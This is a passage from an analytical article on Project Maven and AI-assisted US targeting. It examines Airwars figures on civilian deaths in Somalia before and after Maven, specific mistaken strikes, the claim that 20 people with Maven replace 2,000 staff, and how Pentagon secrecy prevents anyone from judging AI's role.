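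Joseph Chapa, who had earlier argued for better predictions of harm, urged lawmakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He warned that small changes in the input to statistical AI can substantially change its output, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. These are serious problems for image classifiers and language models, but the main error reported at Minab was simpler. An ordinary log showing the date and source of each database entry would have been enough to find it, if someone had read the log before the strike.

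### Somalia

Of the three cases, only Somalia allows a comparison over time. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes there before and after December 2017, when the US military reportedly introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase. The date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. At that stage Maven consisted mainly of image classifiers for finding people and vehicles in drone video, so it supported detection more than the choice of weapons.

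Airwars collects claims from public sources, including local news, social media and official statements. These are its figures for the two years before December 2017 and the two years after. They come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the website Bot Mutiny's summary of the version Shabibi wrote for The Intercept. The deaths per strike are calculated from these figures.

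| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 came from the increase in deaths per strike.

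The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is also uncertain, because it is based on about 9 strikes with reported casualties in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. If the risk had been the same throughout, chance would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four.

Maven could still have led to more strikes. Shabibi points out that the program was meant to find more targets and speed up the work. But in March 2017 President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths.

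The looser rules applied for about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. A better comparison would use three periods: strict rules without Maven, loose rules without Maven, and loose rules with Maven. The second period would contain few strikes, but it would help separate the effect of the looser rules from the effect of Maven.

The way strikes were recorded may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the organisation collecting it seems to have changed partway through the "after" period. On the same page, Airwars estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians in the whole campaign since 2007. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in only four years, which is more than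 Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign. The study probably includes some allegations with weaker evidence of who was responsible, or Airwars may have revised its records.

In one of the best-documented strikes of the "after" period, people made the same kind of mistake without any known help from AI. On 1 April 2018, near the town of El Buur, a US drone strike carried out under the loosened rules killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. A task force had watched live video of people getting into their pickup and mistook the two of them for one adult man. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), the Pentagon's inquiry described a confused team with some inexperienced members, but found that it had followed standard procedures.

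US Africa Command's figures differ greatly from those of Airwars. The Intercept (2020) reported that the command acknowledged only two civilian casualties, Luul and Mariam, from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. Its internal documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone. The command didn't have to accept every report, but its count of two evidently left out some it had received.

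The Intercept's article on Maven included no response from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. Palantir, which supplied a later version of the system, said that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Shabibi writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His figures suggest that Maven's arrival brought no obvious improvement, but they don't show that it made things worse. He acknowledges that the Pentagon's secrecy makes Maven's role nearly impossible to establish.

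Manson also describes a strike in which the software is known to have played a part. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

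Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, someone mistakenly judged it hostile during a raid, while most of the surveillance was pointed elsewhere. A more accurate vehicle detector would have produced the same alert. Commanders who receive more correct detections need more capacity to find out who is in the vehicles, or they may attack more people they know little about.

### Twenty people and two thousand

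The claim that 20 people with Maven can do targeting work that took 2,000 in Iraq in 2003 implies that each Maven user does the work of 100 people. The comparison is fair only if the two groups did the same job.

The 2,000 people in 2003 and the army corps that tested Maven may not have done the same work. In 2003 the United States was invading a country, with a large air campaign. The corps was mainly directing artillery and missiles, which is simpler than air tasking. If the 2,000 included people who planned air missions, the comparison is between a harder job and an easier one. A corps that is not itself fighting a war also has fewer interruptions and less to fear from a mistake.

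The two groups also differed in technology other than AI. By 2022, staffs had better networks, digital maps and far more drone video than in 2003. Connecting databases so that nobody has to retype coordinates saves a lot of labour and requires no AI. Measuring what AI contributes would require comparing two modern teams that had the same data, one with the AI tools and one without.

Headcounts also depend on who is included. In the 2011 Libya campaign, a support centre far from the headquarters did most of the weaponeering. Maven similarly depends on engineers, people who label training pictures and analysts who maintain the databases, all of whom may be left out of the count of 20. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025. Many of those users do other work, so the figure doesn't measure the size of a targeting staff, but it suggests that the whole operation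 involves more than 20 people.

Even if the tasks were identical, the ratio of 20 people to 2,000 would not show whether anything was lost, because that depends on what the other 1,980 people had been doing. If a staff of 2,000 works a ten-hour day on 200 targets, each target gets 100 hours of human work. With a staff of 20, it gets one hour. If the missing 99 hours went on phone calls and copying figures between spreadsheets, nothing useful is lost. If some of them went on checks that would have revealed a playground, the smaller staff is faster partly because it checks less.

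### What secrecy hides

The number of US strikes continues to grow, but less information about them is public. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. It still publishes a count of strikes.

When the command does investigate, it doesn't always explain how. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, which relays Al Jazeera, the command confirmed strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025 but said reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths didn't meet its standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence, which requires US responsibility to be more likely than not. It didn't say whether anyone had interviewed victims, relatives or hospital staff. The command may be right, since there was ground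 fighting in the area at about the same time, but readers can't tell how careful the investigation was.

The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, which prevents even a simple comparison of strikes with and without it. For example, if Maven assisted 30 of the 153 strikes in Somalia and doubled the deaths in them from about 12 to 24, the 12 extra deaths would not stand out in the overall figures, because one or two especially deadly strikes could add as many. If Maven instead halved the deaths in those 30 strikes, the drop of 6 would not stand out either.

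Secrecy makes the choice between options especially hard to study. Investigators may be able to tell from a crater roughly what kind of weapon a force used, but not whether a smaller one was available, whether a program ranked the smaller one fortieth, or whether the staff dropped it because a database entry was blank. The public has not seen a commander's list of options for a strike, with the harm estimate for each, from any of the three campaigns. It is therefore equally hard to confirm complaints that software hides the safer option and claims that software finds it.

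The strikes that outsiders investigate are also an unusual sample. Minab became known because more than a hundred children died in a school that had a website. Journalists may never hear of a strike that kills three people in a village without phone service, and the public record then understates the harm. The record also omits cancelled strikes. If an officer called off an attack because Maven had detected a crowd, the people in that crowd probably don't know it, and the only evidence is in a classified log.
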